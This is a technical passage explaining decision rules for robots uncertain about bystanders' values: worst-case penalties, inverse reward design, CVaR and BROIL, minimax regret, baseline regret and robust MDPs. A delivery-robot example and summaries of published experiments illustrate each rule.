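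In the gridworld with the doll, the worst-case agent puts the doll where the distance to the furthest agent is smallest. The averaging agent carried it closer to most of the others, and the agent that counted only losses left it in place because moving it would have left one of them worse off. Each agent loses 1 point per step, and the first agent gives ten times as much weight to the others' value as to its own reward.

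The worst-case agent therefore made someone worse off to help the person who was furthest away, because the rule compares how well off people end up, regardless of where they started. The worst-case penalty on harm would presumably have left the doll alone, since doing so harms nobody.

The reward for others arrives only at the end, so an agent that expects a bad one has a reason never to finish. Alamdari and colleagues prove that the agent will still finish if every step has a negative reward, later rewards are not discounted, and some policy is sure to finish from every state. Under these conditions, never finishing gives a total reward of minus infinity, while finishing gives a finite total. Their proof is for the averaged reward, but the argument carries over to the worst case because the lowest of finitely many finite values is also finite.

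In the doll example, the minimum is taken over the other people, all of whom exist. Taking it over hypotheses about one person is a different rule with a different purpose. Alamdari and colleagues also define a reward based on the worst-off person, which averages over each person's possible value functions and then takes the lowest average. They relate it to the maximin or "Rawlsian" measure of social welfare, named after the philosopher John Rawls.

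The two rules can lead to different decisions about the bicycle. Suppose a cyclist has a 10% chance of needing it and would lose 22 units if the robot moved it, while a resident is certain to be home and would lose 7 units to the detour. The worst-off rule, applied to expected harm, gives a penalty of 2.2 for moving the bicycle and 7 for the detour. With λ = 1, the robot moves the bicycle. A rule that uses the worst hypothesis about each person gives penalties of 22 and 7, and the robot stays put. The worst-off rule concerns fairness between people, and it is as vulnerable to an error in the 10% estimate as plain averaging is.

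*Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (Harsanyi, 1975), a review of Rawls's theory of justice by the economist John Harsanyi, argues against the worst-off rule. In one example, a doctor has enough antibiotic for one of two patients with pneumonia. One is otherwise healthy, and the other has terminal cancer and would gain a few months. Rawls's principle gives the drug to the cancer patient, who is worse off, although the healthy patient would gain far more. A penalty on harm measured against inaction doesn't require this choice. Whichever patient goes without the drug is no worse off than if the doctor had done nothing, so the penalty is zero either way and the choice depends only on the task reward.

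### Planning for what the designer left out

The best-known experiments with worst-case planning over a set of reward functions come from work on designers' mistakes. In *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017), an engineer called Alice writes a reward function for a robot, expecting it to encounter only grass and dirt. The function rewards the robot for reaching a target quickly and staying off the grass. The robot later encounters lava, which the function doesn't cover, and the shortest route to the target runs through it.

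Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the robot treat Alice's reward function as evidence about what she wants, given the environment she had in mind when she wrote it. The robot works out how it would behave in that training environment under the function she wrote, and asks how good this behaviour would be under each candidate for her true reward:

probability of a candidate ∝ prior probability · exp(β · value of the training behaviour under the candidate) / Z

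The number β measures how good the robot assumes Alice is at designing rewards. Z corrects for candidates that would make any behaviour look good. A candidate that penalises lava and one that rewards it lead to the same behaviour on a map without lava, so Alice's choice gives the robot no reason to prefer either, and it stays uncertain about things like lava that she didn't consider.

It then draws a sample of candidates from this distribution as its model set and chooses the path whose lowest reward over the sample is highest. The sampled functions describe Alice's wishes, not a bystander's, but a similar calculation could produce a set of bystander models. If a designer tested a delivery robot only in an empty yard, the robot would have no information about how bad it is to move a bicycle, so its sample would include functions that penalise moving one heavily.

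The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues measured how often the robot entered a lava cell. In the simplest experiment, the robot had a separate indicator for each kind of terrain, including lava. In another, it had two sensors that agreed in training but disagreed about lava, which one registered as grass and the other as the target. In both experiments, the cautious robot entered lava less often than a robot that took Alice's function literally.

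In two harder experiments, the robot had no lava indicator and saw only 50 numbers for each cell, drawn from a distribution that depended on the terrain. Alice's reward was 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. In one experiment, the researchers used linear regression to fit this reward to 1,000 samples of the familiar terrain, and the cautious robot again mostly avoided the lava. In the other, a classifier first labelled each cell as dirt, grass or target. Every method did worse there, partly because the classifier could easily label lava as a target.

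Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also compared choosing the worst candidate once for a whole path with choosing it again at each step. Suppose a path crosses lava and ice. One candidate gives −10 for lava and +1 for ice, and another gives the reverse. The whole path scores −9 under either candidate, but −20 if the robot picks the worst candidate at each step. The step-by-step version is more pessimistic than any single candidate, but it avoided the traps more reliably. They suggest this was because the robot had a limited sample of candidates. The whole-path version worked only if a single sampled candidate was pessimistic about every dangerous terrain.

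The zero point affected the results, as it does with utility functions. If the designer adjusts the candidates so that one action always scores zero, a worst-case robot takes that action unless some alternative is better under every candidate. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried setting the zero at the robot's starting state, at its average behaviour in training, and at a measure of all the reward available on the map. Using the starting state tends to make an uncertain robot stay where it is, as a baseline of inaction does. Average training behaviour worked best, probably because the test maps closely resembled the training maps. The researchers expected the best choice to vary with the situation.

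Their robot avoids good surprises as well as bad ones, so it would also steer clear of a pot of gold that Alice hadn't mentioned. They expected follow-up questions to the designer to fix this, and *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) builds on the code of a method that asks such questions. The approach also needs candidate reward functions that are reasonably close to the truth. If the robot described terrain only by colour, there might be no simple reward function of colour that matched what Alice wanted, and the worst case over the sample would then offer little protection.

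### Harsanyi's objection

Suppose you live in New York and can choose between a tedious, badly paid job there and an excellent one in Chicago. To take the Chicago job, you would have to fly, with a tiny chance that the plane will crash. Maximin compares only the worst outcomes, which are a poor job if you stay and death if you go. Harsanyi points out that maximin therefore requires you to stay, however safe the flight and however much you prefer the Chicago job. By the same reasoning, you could never cross a street or drive over a bridge.

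His underlying complaint is that it is irrational to let an event settle your decision no matter how unlikely you think it is. The worst-case robot does this. If the chance that the owner needs the bicycle is one in a million, moving it causes 0.000022 units of expected harm and earns 10 units of task reward, yet at λ = 1 the robot still does nothing. With a small enough λ it would move the bicycle, but it would then also do so on mornings when the owner was almost certain to come.

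According to Harsanyi, maximin and related rules were the prevailing approach to rational choice under uncertainty from the mid-1940s to the mid-1950s, until theorists saw how often they led to unacceptable decisions. He grants that maximin sometimes leads to reasonable decisions, but only where maximising expected utility would lead to much the same ones. Where the two differ widely, he thinks maximising expected utility always leads to the better decision.

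This is persuasive for flights, since accident records give a good estimate of the risk. Rawls's defence was that people choosing the basic rules of their society, without knowing their place in it, have no basis for estimating probabilities. A robot on its first day in a new street is in a somewhat similar position. The averaging robot that put p at 0.1 when it was 0.5 also maximised expected utility by its own estimate, but it chose the worst of the three plans.

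If a designer has no probabilities and treats every model as equally likely, the robot's choice depends on how the designer wrote the list of models. With only Models 1 and 2, the probability that a person is there is 1/2. If the designer replaces the single model of a person with twelve that have different goals and ways of choosing, and keeps one model for the empty street, the probability becomes 12/13. With λ = 1 and the same harm figures in all twelve models, the robot takes the detour under the two-model list and does nothing under the thirteen-model list, although it has no new information about the street.

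Still, complete ignorance is rare. A robot may not know whether p is 0.05 or 0.3 but have good reason to think it isn't one in a million. Harsanyi's objection is strongest when the robot has rough information like this and the rule doesn't use it.

### Averaging over the worst fraction of cases

*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR), a risk measure from finance, uses rough probabilities without relying on them completely. It is a plan's average score over its worst cases, and the designer chooses what fraction of cases to count. Counting all cases gives the ordinary average, and counting a small enough fraction gives the worst case.

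Suppose the robot estimates a 10% chance that the bicycle's owner is there, and λ is 1. Moving the bicycle scores 10 if nobody is there and −12 if the owner is. The owner is there in half of the worst 20% of cases and nobody is there in the other half, so their average score is −1.

| Share of cases counted | Chance of the owner within that share | A: move the bicycle | B: take the detour | N: do nothing | Choice |
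|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 7.8 | 5.3 | 0 | A |
| 50% | 20% | 5.6 | 4.6 | 0 | A |
| 20% | 50% | −1 | 2.5 | 0 | B |
| 5% | 100% | −12 | −1 | 0 | N |

Counting only the worst fraction f of cases has the same effect here as dividing p by f, up to a maximum of 1. In general, CVaR is the worst average score over all probability distributions that raise each model's probability by a factor of at most 1/f. A designer who counts the worst 20% therefore allows for the robot's probabilities being up to five times too low. If the robot assumes 0.1 when the true probability is 0.5, this allowance exactly covers the error, and the robot takes the detour.

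With the same setting, a robot that assumed p was 0.001 would act as if p were 0.005 and still move the bicycle. If the robot gives a model a probability of zero, it will ignore that model whatever the value of f.

A related measure, *value at risk*, is the score at the boundary of the worst cases, however bad the scores beyond it are. At 20%, moving the bicycle has a value at risk of 10, because 90% of cases score that well. The robot would therefore move the bicycle even if the owner could lose a thousand units.

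Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, used CVaR to plan when an agent is uncertain about a reward function. They objected that worst-case methods make agents too cautious. A car should slow down for an unfamiliar object in the road, but a vacuum cleaner that meets a new pattern on the floor needn't treat it as lava. For a list of models with probabilities, they compute CVaR with the formula

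CVaR = the largest value, over all numbers σ, of σ − (1/f) · average of max{0, σ − score}

For moving the bicycle with f = 0.2, the best σ is 10, and the formula gives 10 − 5 · (0.1 · 22) = −1, as in the table. The formula also lets a computer find the best policy by linear programming, a standard method for maximising a quantity under linear constraints. In the paper's tests on a laptop, solving a gridworld with 3,600 states took about two minutes, not counting the time needed to obtain the distribution over rewards.

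Their method, which they call BROIL, maximises a mixture of the ordinary average and CVaR:

w · average + (1 − w) · CVaR

The designer chooses w between 0 and 1. If the delivery robot counts the worst 5% of cases, it stays put when w is below about 0.16, takes the detour when w is between about 0.16 and 0.81, and moves the bicycle when w is higher. A designer can therefore use a strict measure of the worst cases without letting it alone determine what the robot does.

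In one experiment, Brown and colleagues had an agent maintain a machine that passes through four stages of ageing. At each stage the agent could replace parts, at a roughly known cost, or do nothing, which was usually cheap but occasionally very expensive, especially for an old machine. They drew 2,000 possible sets of costs and computed CVaR over the worst 1%. The agent never replaced parts when all the weight was on the average, but when all the weight was on CVaR it always replaced them at the last stage and did so with some probability at the two stages before. Like the delivery robot that draws lots, it hedged between possible costs. The mixed policies gave up a little average reward and avoided most of the very large losses.

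In the other experiment, an agent saw one demonstration of how to cross a grid of white and red cells. The demonstrator kept to the white cells but didn't show what to do in one corner, where the shortest way out crossed red ones. Brown and colleagues drew 2,000 reward functions that could explain the demonstration and used the worst 5% as the worst case. The agent that maximised the average reward across these functions took the shortcut. An older worst-case method, which tries to match the demonstrator as closely as possible under the least favourable reward, always avoided the red cells but moved so randomly that it was sometimes slow to get out.

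BROIL's behaviour depended on whether the researchers used the reward itself or measured it relative to the demonstrator's. When they used the reward itself and put all the weight on CVaR, the agent cut through a single red cell. Some of the sampled reward functions penalised white cells nearly as heavily as red ones, so a long detour on white was risky too. When they measured reward relative to the demonstrator's, the agent avoided red completely. The demonstrator had never entered a red cell, so entering one would score much worse than the demonstrator under any function that penalised red heavily.

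In this second experiment, BROIL had a better average and better worst cases than the older worst-case method and a method that ignores risk. However, Brown and colleagues scored every policy on the same 2,000 reward functions that BROIL had used for planning. The comparison therefore shows that BROIL finds good compromises when its distribution is correct, but it doesn't test a wrong distribution, which is the main worry with bystanders.

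Obtaining the distribution can also take a lot of computation, because the standard method solves a planning problem for every reward function it considers. Brown and colleagues expected this to be difficult in complex tasks. They suggested using policy gradients, which improve a policy in small steps, to extend the planning to continuous states and actions. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) takes up that approach.

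## Minimising the largest regret

At λ = 1 the worst-case robot leaves its parcel undelivered, because each useful plan might do more harm than the delivery is worth. It ignores the reward lost by staying put. If the street turns out to be empty, the robot has given up 10 units of reward without protecting anyone. *Minimax regret* also counts this kind of loss, by comparing each plan with the one the robot would have chosen had it known the true bystander model.

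The *regret* of a plan π under a model m is

regret(π, m) = (score of the best available plan under m) − (score of π under m)

where the score is the task reward minus λ times the harm, as before. A plan's *maximum regret* is its largest regret under any model in the set, and the minimax-regret rule picks the plan whose maximum regret is smallest.

The rule goes back to the statistician Leonard Savage. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, credit his 1951 paper, *The Theory of Statistical Decision*. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, cite his 1954 book, *The Foundations of Statistics*, and say that he suggested the rule without endorsing it.

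At λ = 1, the delivery robot's best plan is to move the bicycle under Model 1 (nobody there) and to do nothing under Model 2 (a person needs it).

| Plan | Score under Model 1 | Score under Model 2 | Regret under Model 1 | Regret under Model 2 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N: do nothing | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| A: move the bicycle | 10 | −12 | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| B: take the detour | 6 | −1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |

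The rule selects the detour. The worst-case penalty favoured doing nothing because the detour's worst case was one unit lower (−1 against 0), even though the detour is 6 units better when the street is empty. If one of the two models is true, the detour is at most 4 units worse than the best plan, so it is also at most 4 units worse on average, whatever the probability p that the person is there.

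As with the worst-case penalty, the robot can do better by choosing at random. If it picks A with probability q and B otherwise, its expected regret is 4(1 − q) under Model 1 and 12q + (1 − q) under Model 2. Both equal 3.2 at q = 1/5, and no other mix has a lower maximum.

By choosing this mix, the minimax-regret robot behaves as if p were 4/15, whereas the worst-case robot behaves as if p were 1. The averaging robot was indifferent between A and B at p = 4/15, and this is also where the robot's ignorance leads to the most regret. Even the best plan then has an expected regret of 3.2, while at any other p some plan has less.

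Minimax regret still ignores the real value of p, so Harsanyi's objection applies here too. In his example, suppose the job in Chicago is worth 100 units more than the one in New York, and dying in a plane crash is 100,000 units worse than staying. The regret of staying is 100 if the flight would have been safe, and the regret of flying is 100,000 if the plane crashes. Under minimax regret you stay in New York, as you would under maximin. In the bicycle example, the robot loses less by ignoring p under minimax regret than under the worst-case rule. If the owner's chance of coming is one in a million, the worst-case robot gives up 10 units and the minimax-regret robot gives up 4.

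### Harm to someone who is really there

Limiting a robot's regret does not necessarily limit the harm it does. If the person is there, the detour leaves them 7 units worse off than if the robot had stayed where it was. The robot's own score is then −1, which would not be allowed under the worst-case rule.

Some limit on harm does follow from the regret rule, but it is looser. Since doing nothing is always available, a plan's score under any model can't fall below zero by more than the plan's maximum regret. It follows that

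λ · harm ≤ task reward + maximum regret

This allows up to 10 units of harm for the detour. Under the worst-case rule, the limit would be the task reward alone, which is 6.

The difference is clearest when the robot has only one useful plan. Suppose it can either do nothing or take a route that earns 10 units and does 19 units of harm if a person is there. With λ = 1, doing nothing has a maximum regret of 10 and the route has a maximum regret of 9, so the robot takes the route. In general, it does so whenever the possible harm is less than twice the reward. An averaging robot would follow the same rule if it assumed a 50% chance that a person is there, an assumption that may be sensible in a busy street but that the designer never made.

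Drawing lots between A and B lowers the maximum regret from 4 to 3.2, but it raises the expected harm to a person who is there from 7 units to 10, because the robot moves their bicycle one time in five.

The penalty weight also means something different under the two rules.

| Rule (no drawing of lots) | Moves the bicycle | Takes the detour | Does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case penalty | λ below 0.27 | λ from 0.27 to 0.86 | λ above 0.86 |
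| Minimax regret | λ below 0.53 | λ from 0.53 to 2.29 | λ above 2.29 |

At λ = 0.5, the worst-case robot takes the detour, while the minimax-regret robot moves the bicycle. A designer who switches from the worst-case penalty to minimax regret would therefore have to raise λ to keep the robot similarly cautious.

### Unused options and units of measurement

The regret of a plan depends on what else the robot could have done, so adding an option can change which plan the robot chooses, even if it would never choose the new one. Suppose the robot has a fourth plan, C, to drive over the bicycle at full speed and save enough time to deliver a second parcel. Plan C earns 20 units and does 60 units of harm under Model 2, so with λ = 1 it scores 20 if the street is empty and −40 if the person is there.

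| Plan | Largest regret without C | Regret under Model 1 with C | Regret under Model 2 with C | Largest regret with C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N: do nothing | 10 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| A: move the bicycle | 12 | 10 | 12 | 12 |
| B: take the detour | 4 | 14 | 1 | 14 |
| C: drive over it | – | 0 | 40 | 40 |

Adding the reckless plan C makes the robot less careful, even though the robot rejects C for having by far the largest regret. C raises the best possible result on an empty street from 10 to 20, so the detour now falls 14 units short and the robot moves the bicycle instead.

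This breaks a principle that decision theorists call the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Averaging and the worst-case penalty both satisfy it, because they score each plan independently of the others. A designer could remove C from the list before computing regrets, but then someone has to decide which plans are too reckless to count, and in a Markov decision process the list normally contains every policy the robot could follow.

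The other weakness is that the robot's choice depends on the scale used to record each person's values. Suppose the robot must choose between two routes that both earn 10 units. On the route past the railing, a cyclist loses 4 units if she is there. On the route across a ramp, a wheelchair user loses 6 units if he is there. The model set contains two hypotheses, one in which only the cyclist is there and one in which only the wheelchair user is. With λ = 1, the largest regret is 4 for the railing route and 6 for the ramp route, so the robot passes the railing. If the designer had recorded the cyclist's values on a scale twice as large, the figures would be 8 and 6, and the robot would cross the ramp even though nothing about either person had changed.

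The worst-case penalty has the same defect, but minimax regret avoids a related problem. A utility function that rates every outcome equally low can dominate a maximin rule. It doesn't affect minimax regret, because every plan does equally badly under it and so has zero regret. Minimax regret therefore requires different people's utilities to have a common unit, but not a common zero point.

Choosing the unit is hard because a person's choices don't reveal it. Braziunas and Boutilier (2012), in *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities*, follow the usual practice of giving a user's best outcome the value 1 and the worst outcome the value 0. This works for a program that serves one user. If a designer did the same for each bystander, with the two routes as the only possible outcomes, the harm to the cyclist and the harm to the wheelchair user would both be 1 by definition,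 even if one of them stood to lose a minute and the other a hospital appointment.

### Regret against a trusted plan

The trouble with unused options arises because the standard of comparison is the best available plan, which changes with the list. A designer can instead compare every plan with one fixed plan that people already trust, such as the route that human couriers take. Petrik, Ghavamzadeh and Chow (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, propose choosing the plan with the highest

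guaranteed gain = smallest value, over all models m, of [score(π, m) − score(trusted plan, m)]

The trusted plan has a guaranteed gain of zero. The chosen plan can't have a lower one, so it does at least as well as the trusted plan under every model in the set.

If the trusted plan is to do nothing, the second score is always zero and the formula gives the worst-case penalty again, so the robot does nothing at λ = 1. If the trusted plan is the detour, the robot takes the detour. Moving the bicycle would gain 4 units in an empty street but lose 11 if the person is there, and doing nothing would lose 6 in an empty street. Adding plan C makes no difference, because C would lose 39 units under Model 2. This approach relies on the couriers' judgement, so if their usual route blocks someone's way, the robot's probably will too.

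The formula takes the difference between the two plans under each model before looking for the worst case, and this order matters. Petrik and colleagues illustrate this with a process in which every policy ends with a gain or loss of 10, depending on which model is true. A new policy also earns 1 unit on the way, so it gets 11 or −9, while the trusted policy gets 10 or −10. The new policy is 1 unit better under either model, but a common safety test rejects it because the test compares the new policy's worst result, −9, with the trusted policy's best, +10. For a delivery robot choosing between two equally late routes, the shared uncertainty might be how much a late parcel annoys the customer.

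Choosing at random can help here too. In another of their examples, one action beats the trusted policy by 1 unit under the first model and matches it under the second, while another action does the reverse. Neither action guarantees a gain, but choosing between them with equal probability gives an expected gain of ½ unit under both models.

Petrik and colleagues deal with uncertainty about how the environment changes, not about anyone's values. They prove that finding the best policy exactly is NP-hard in this setting. Their approximate method assumes that the effects of the trusted policy are known exactly, which is reasonable if most of the data came from running that policy. They tested the method on a simulated grid of customers using a website, averaging over 40 runs. With little data, it kept to the trusted policy where its model was poor, departed from it where the model was good,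 and improved on it overall. A planner that treated its estimated model as correct sometimes did much worse than the trusted policy.

### Searching a continuous set of rewards

With two models and three plans, the regrets are easy to work out by hand. Regan and Boutilier show how to compute them when the set contains infinitely many reward functions and the plans are policies in a Markov decision process.

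In a process with 10 states and 5 actions, a reward function is a list of 50 numbers, one for each action in each state. The designer expresses what is known about these numbers as linear inequalities, for example that one number lies between −1 and 1, or that it exceeds another by at most 1. Each inequality rules out some of the possible lists. The remaining lists form a *polytope*, a flat-sided shape like a polygon but in more dimensions. Suppose a cyclist assigns one value between −1 and 1 to having her bicycle at the railing and another to having it at the rack. The possible pairs of values form a square. If her behaviour also shows that she values the railing at most 1 unit more than the rack, this removes one corner of the square and leaves a five-sided shape.

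They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. Its value is then a weighted sum:

value = sum over states s and actions a of r(s, a) · f(s, a)

where r is the reward and f is the discounted frequency. For any policy, the reward function that gives it the most regret lies at a corner of the polytope. If the designer knows only an upper and a lower bound for each of the 50 numbers, however, the polytope has 2⁵⁰ corners, or about a million billion, so a computer can't check them all.

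Regan and Boutilier treat the problem as a game. A planner picks a policy, and an adversary replies with a challenge, which consists of a reward function from the set and a rival policy that does better under it. The computer keeps a short list of challenges and repeats the following steps, a procedure called constraint generation:

1. Find the policy with the smallest maximum regret against the challenges on the list.
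2. Search the whole set for the challenge that gives this policy the most regret.
3. If that regret is no larger than the figure from step 1, stop. Otherwise add the challenge to the list and start again.

In the bicycle example, suppose the list starts with only "Model 1, rival plan A". The planner picks A, which has no regret against that challenge. The adversary then adds "Model 2, rival plan N", which gives A a regret of 12. Faced with both challenges, the planner picks the mix of A and B from earlier, whose largest regret is 3.2. The procedure ends there because the adversary can't find a challenge that gives this mix a larger regret.

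In larger problems, step 2 takes most of the time because the adversary has to choose the reward and the rival policy together. Regan and Boutilier write this step as an optimisation with a yes-or-no variable for every action in every state, which they could solve exactly only for small processes. Allowing fractional values for those variables made it far faster, and the average error in the minimax regret was well under 10% in tests. Each calculation for a process with 90 states and 10 actions then took less than three seconds. But this shortcut can miss the adversary's strongest choice of reward and policy, so any error underestimates the regret, which is worse than overestimating it for a robot that is supposed to be careful.

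A robot with a short list of bystander models does not need the adversary's search. It computes the best score under each model once, and the planner then controls one regret for each model. Continuous sets of models are harder to handle because the method requires a plan's score to be a weighted sum of the unknown rewards. The definition of harm has a floor at zero, which breaks that condition, so a designer would have to adapt the method.

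Maximin is much quicker to compute, but it uses less of what the designer knows. If each reward has its own bounds, every policy does worst when all the rewards are at their lower bounds, so the upper bounds never affect the choice. Suppose one action is worth between 4 and 5 and another is worth between 3.9 and 50. Maximin picks the first, which could turn out to be 46 units worse than the second. Minimax regret picks the second, which can be at most 1.1 units worse than the first.

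Regan and Boutilier compared the two rules on 20 randomly generated processes with 10 states and 5 actions, while a program narrowed the bounds by asking questions. The minimax-regret policies came much closer to the best policy under the true rewards, which the planner did not know. The maximin policies led on worst-case value, which is what maximin maximises, only at the very start. Part of minimax regret's later advantage came from asking better questions, because the regret calculation identified which rewards mattered. The early stage is therefore the fairer guide to worst-case value for a robot that can't ask anyone, and at that stage each rule seems to do best by its own standard.

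### Unfamiliar partners

*A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis, 2025) applies minimax regret to agents that learn by trial and error and must then cooperate with partners they have never met. Unlike a bystander, a partner shares at least part of the agent's goal. But the agent faces the same difficulty with both, because it has a set of ways the other might behave and no reliable probabilities for them.

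Villin and colleagues' method trains the agent while an opposing process adjusts how often the agent meets each partner. For minimax regret, the process shifts towards partners with whom the agent falls furthest short of what is achievable. For maximin, it shifts towards those with whom the agent scores lowest. The researchers point out that under maximin, if the agent does badly with some partner whatever it does, the process can keep pairing them and the agent learns nothing. The agent's regret with such a partner is zero, so under minimax regret the process leaves that partner out.

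In one experiment, the agent played three rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Two players who cooperate get 4 points each, two who defect get 1 each, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 while the cooperator gets 0. The agent trained with nine simple strategies, such as always defecting or copying the other player's last move, and with copies of itself. Villin and colleagues then tested it with 512 new strategies that were slight variations on the nine.

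| Training rule | Average score, training partners | Lowest score, training partners | Largest regret, training partners | Average score, new partners | Lowest score, new partners | Largest regret, new partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | 7.69 | 3.00 | 9.00 | 8.34 | 3.00 | 9.00 |
| Minimax regret | 8.23 | 2.26 | 3.79 | 7.96 | 2.78 | 4.35 |
| Every partner equally often | 8.54 | 2.00 | 4.97 | 8.07 | 2.48 | 5.63 |

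The maximin agent mostly defected, because its worst partner was one who always defects. This secured at least 3 points, but the agent had met almost no cooperative partners in training and had not learned how to respond to them. Two players who defect in all three rounds get 3 points each when they could have had 12, a regret of 9. Like the delivery robot that stays put, the agent avoided the worst outcome but gave up most of what it could have gained. The minimax-regret agent had a slightly lower minimum, but its largest regret was less than half the maximin agent's. With the new partners, however, the maximin agent had the best average.

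Villin and colleagues also prove a limit on how much a policy's worst-case regret can grow if every real partner is close to one in the training set. The limit is too loose to be useful in this experiment, because it allows an increase of 22.5 points when nobody can score more than 15 in three rounds. The actual increase was about 0.6.

The results were different in a harder task, in which two cooks share a small kitchen and each earn 20 points for every soup they deliver. The agent trained with ten partners that had learned to cook and differed in how much they valued the other cook's reward and how strongly they avoided losses. With these partners, minimax regret again had the lowest maximum regret, at 231 points, compared with 266 for maximin and 358 for equal weights. With ten new partners, maximum regret was 248 for minimax regret and 266 for maximin, too close to tell which is lower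 given the standard error of 28 on the minimax-regret figure. With benchmark partners made by other researchers, maximin had the lower maximum regret, at 118 compared with 187. Maximin also had a higher average score than minimax regret on all three sets of partners.

Villin and colleagues suggest that their estimates of the best achievable score may have been too rough. To compute regret, they had to train a separate agent to estimate that score for each partner, whereas maximin requires only the score that the agent actually gets. *ROTATE* (2025), another study of cooperation with strangers, sets up a minimax-regret game between the agent and a program that generates new teammates for it, rather than using a fixed list of partners.

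### Rare situations in training

Abdel Sadek and colleagues use minimax regret against *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent learns a goal that fits its training but differs from the one its designers intended. In their main example, a simulated mouse gets a reward for finding cheese in a maze. During training the cheese is nearly always in the top left corner, so a mouse that learns to go there does almost as well as one that learns to find cheese.

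Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that ordinary training, which maximises the average reward, can't rule out a mouse that always goes to the corner, even when the cheese is elsewhere. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the cheese is outside the corner in 1% of the mazes. This mouse loses at most 0.01 on average, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible average may produce it. Its regret in a maze with the cheese elsewhere can be close to 1, however rare such mazes are. They also prove that a policy whose maximum regret is within 0.01 of the lowest possible must come within 0.01 of the best average reward in any mix of mazes.

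This guarantee is so strong because the mouse can see the maze. One policy can be best in every maze, so the smallest possible maximum regret is zero. The delivery robot can't see which bystander model is true, and none of its policies has a maximum regret below 3.2. Abdel Sadek and colleagues derive a version of the guarantee for agents that can't see everything, which adds this unavoidable regret to the limit. They also assume that the correct reward is available during training, even in the rare mazes. Their study therefore tests minimax regret as a way to find neglected situations, not as a way to handle the robot's uncertainty about what a bystander wants.

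They tested the idea in three gridworlds. In the first, ordinary training taught the mouse to look for the cheese reliably only when the cheese was away from the corner in at least about 10% of mazes. The regret-based methods let an adversary choose the training mazes, favouring those where the mouse's regret seemed largest, and all of them succeeded at 1%. In a second gridworld, where the cheese usually sat on a dish, ordinary training also succeeded at 1%. The strongest regret-based method could alter mazes as well as select them, and it used the exact value of the best achievable reward. It was robust in all three gridworlds at every nonzero share of unusual mazes they tried, down to 0.001%.

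The method could fail when the best achievable reward was not known exactly. In the third gridworld, the mouse collected keys to open chests. Training mazes mostly had few keys and many chests, while test mazes had many keys and few chests, so a mouse that had learned to collect keys for their own sake wasted time. The adversary used the highest reward the mouse had earned in a maze as its estimate of the best achievable there. The mouse rarely did well by chance in mazes with few chests, so these estimates were too low, and the adversary missed the mazes where the mouse had most to learn. The version that could alter mazes did worse than ordinary training, apparently because its extra freedom let it follow the faulty estimates further.

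## Worst cases over many steps: robust Markov decision processes

In the bicycle example, the robot had three plans and their scores under each bystander model. A robot that crosses a town makes thousands of small choices while people move around. It can't compare policies one by one, because even with only 100 states and 4 actions, there are 4¹⁰⁰ ways to assign an action to every state, or about 10⁶⁰.

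Ordinary planning methods work out the best action one state at a time, and *robust Markov decision processes* (robust MDPs) extend this approach to worst cases. The survey *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) defines a robust MDP as an MDP with a set of possible transition functions instead of a single known one. Planning one state at a time works well for some kinds of uncertainty, but it can fail badly when the uncertainty is about one person's goals.

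### From bystander models to transition probabilities

When a robot and a person act at the same time, what happens next depends on both. Let b stand for the person's action. Under bystander model m, the probability that the robot's action a leads from state s to state s′ is

P(s′ | s, a, m) = sum over b of P(b | s, m) · P(s′ | s, a, b)

The first factor is the chance that the person does b, which comes from the bystander model. The second describes the physical result of the two actions together.

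Suppose the robot reaches a crossing while a person stands at the kerb. She steps out with probability 0.7 if she is going to the bus stop and 0.2 if she is going to the bakery. If the robot drives on, it blocks her way with the same probabilities. The two bystander models, one for each destination, therefore give two transition functions. More generally, any set of bystander models gives a robust MDP with one transition function for each model.

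The model also determines the penalty, because the harm depends on what she wants. To plan one state at a time, the designer has to penalize harm at the step where it happens. This changes the definition of harm slightly. If the floor at zero applies at every step, helping someone at one step can't make up for harming them at another.

### The robust Bellman equation

In an ordinary MDP, the value of each state under the best policy satisfies the *Bellman equation*:

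V(s) = largest value, over actions a, of [r(s, a) + γ · average of V(s′)]

Here r(s, a) is the immediate reward, and the average is over the states that may come next. A computer can start with a rough guess for every value and apply the equation to all the states again and again until the numbers stop changing. This procedure is value iteration. The robust version adds a search for the worst model:

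V(s) = largest value, over actions a, of {smallest value, over models m, of [r(s, a, m) + γ · average of V(s′) under m]}

Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2020), in *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, credit this approach to two 2005 papers, one by Iyengar and one by Nilim and El Ghaoui.

At the crossing, suppose driving on leads to a state worth 10 if the person stays on the kerb and −6 after the penalty if she steps out. Waiting is worth 3. Without discounting, driving on is worth 0.8 · 10 − 0.2 · 6 = 6.8 if she is going to the bakery, and 0.3 · 10 − 0.7 · 6 = −1.2 if she is going to the bus stop. The robust equation uses the lower figure, so the robot waits.

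With a short list of models, this takes only a little more work than ordinary planning, because the computer repeats the inner calculation for each model. Suilen and colleagues report that two programs for checking probabilistic systems, PRISM and Storm, already include such methods.

### Rectangularity

The robust Bellman equation uses the worst model for each state and action separately. This gives the right answer if the set of possible models is *rectangular*, meaning that any possibility at one state can occur together with any possibility at another. For example, if two unknown probabilities can each lie anywhere between 0 and 1 regardless of the other, the possible pairs fill a square when plotted as points. If the two must always be equal, the possible pairs form only a diagonal line, so the set is not rectangular.

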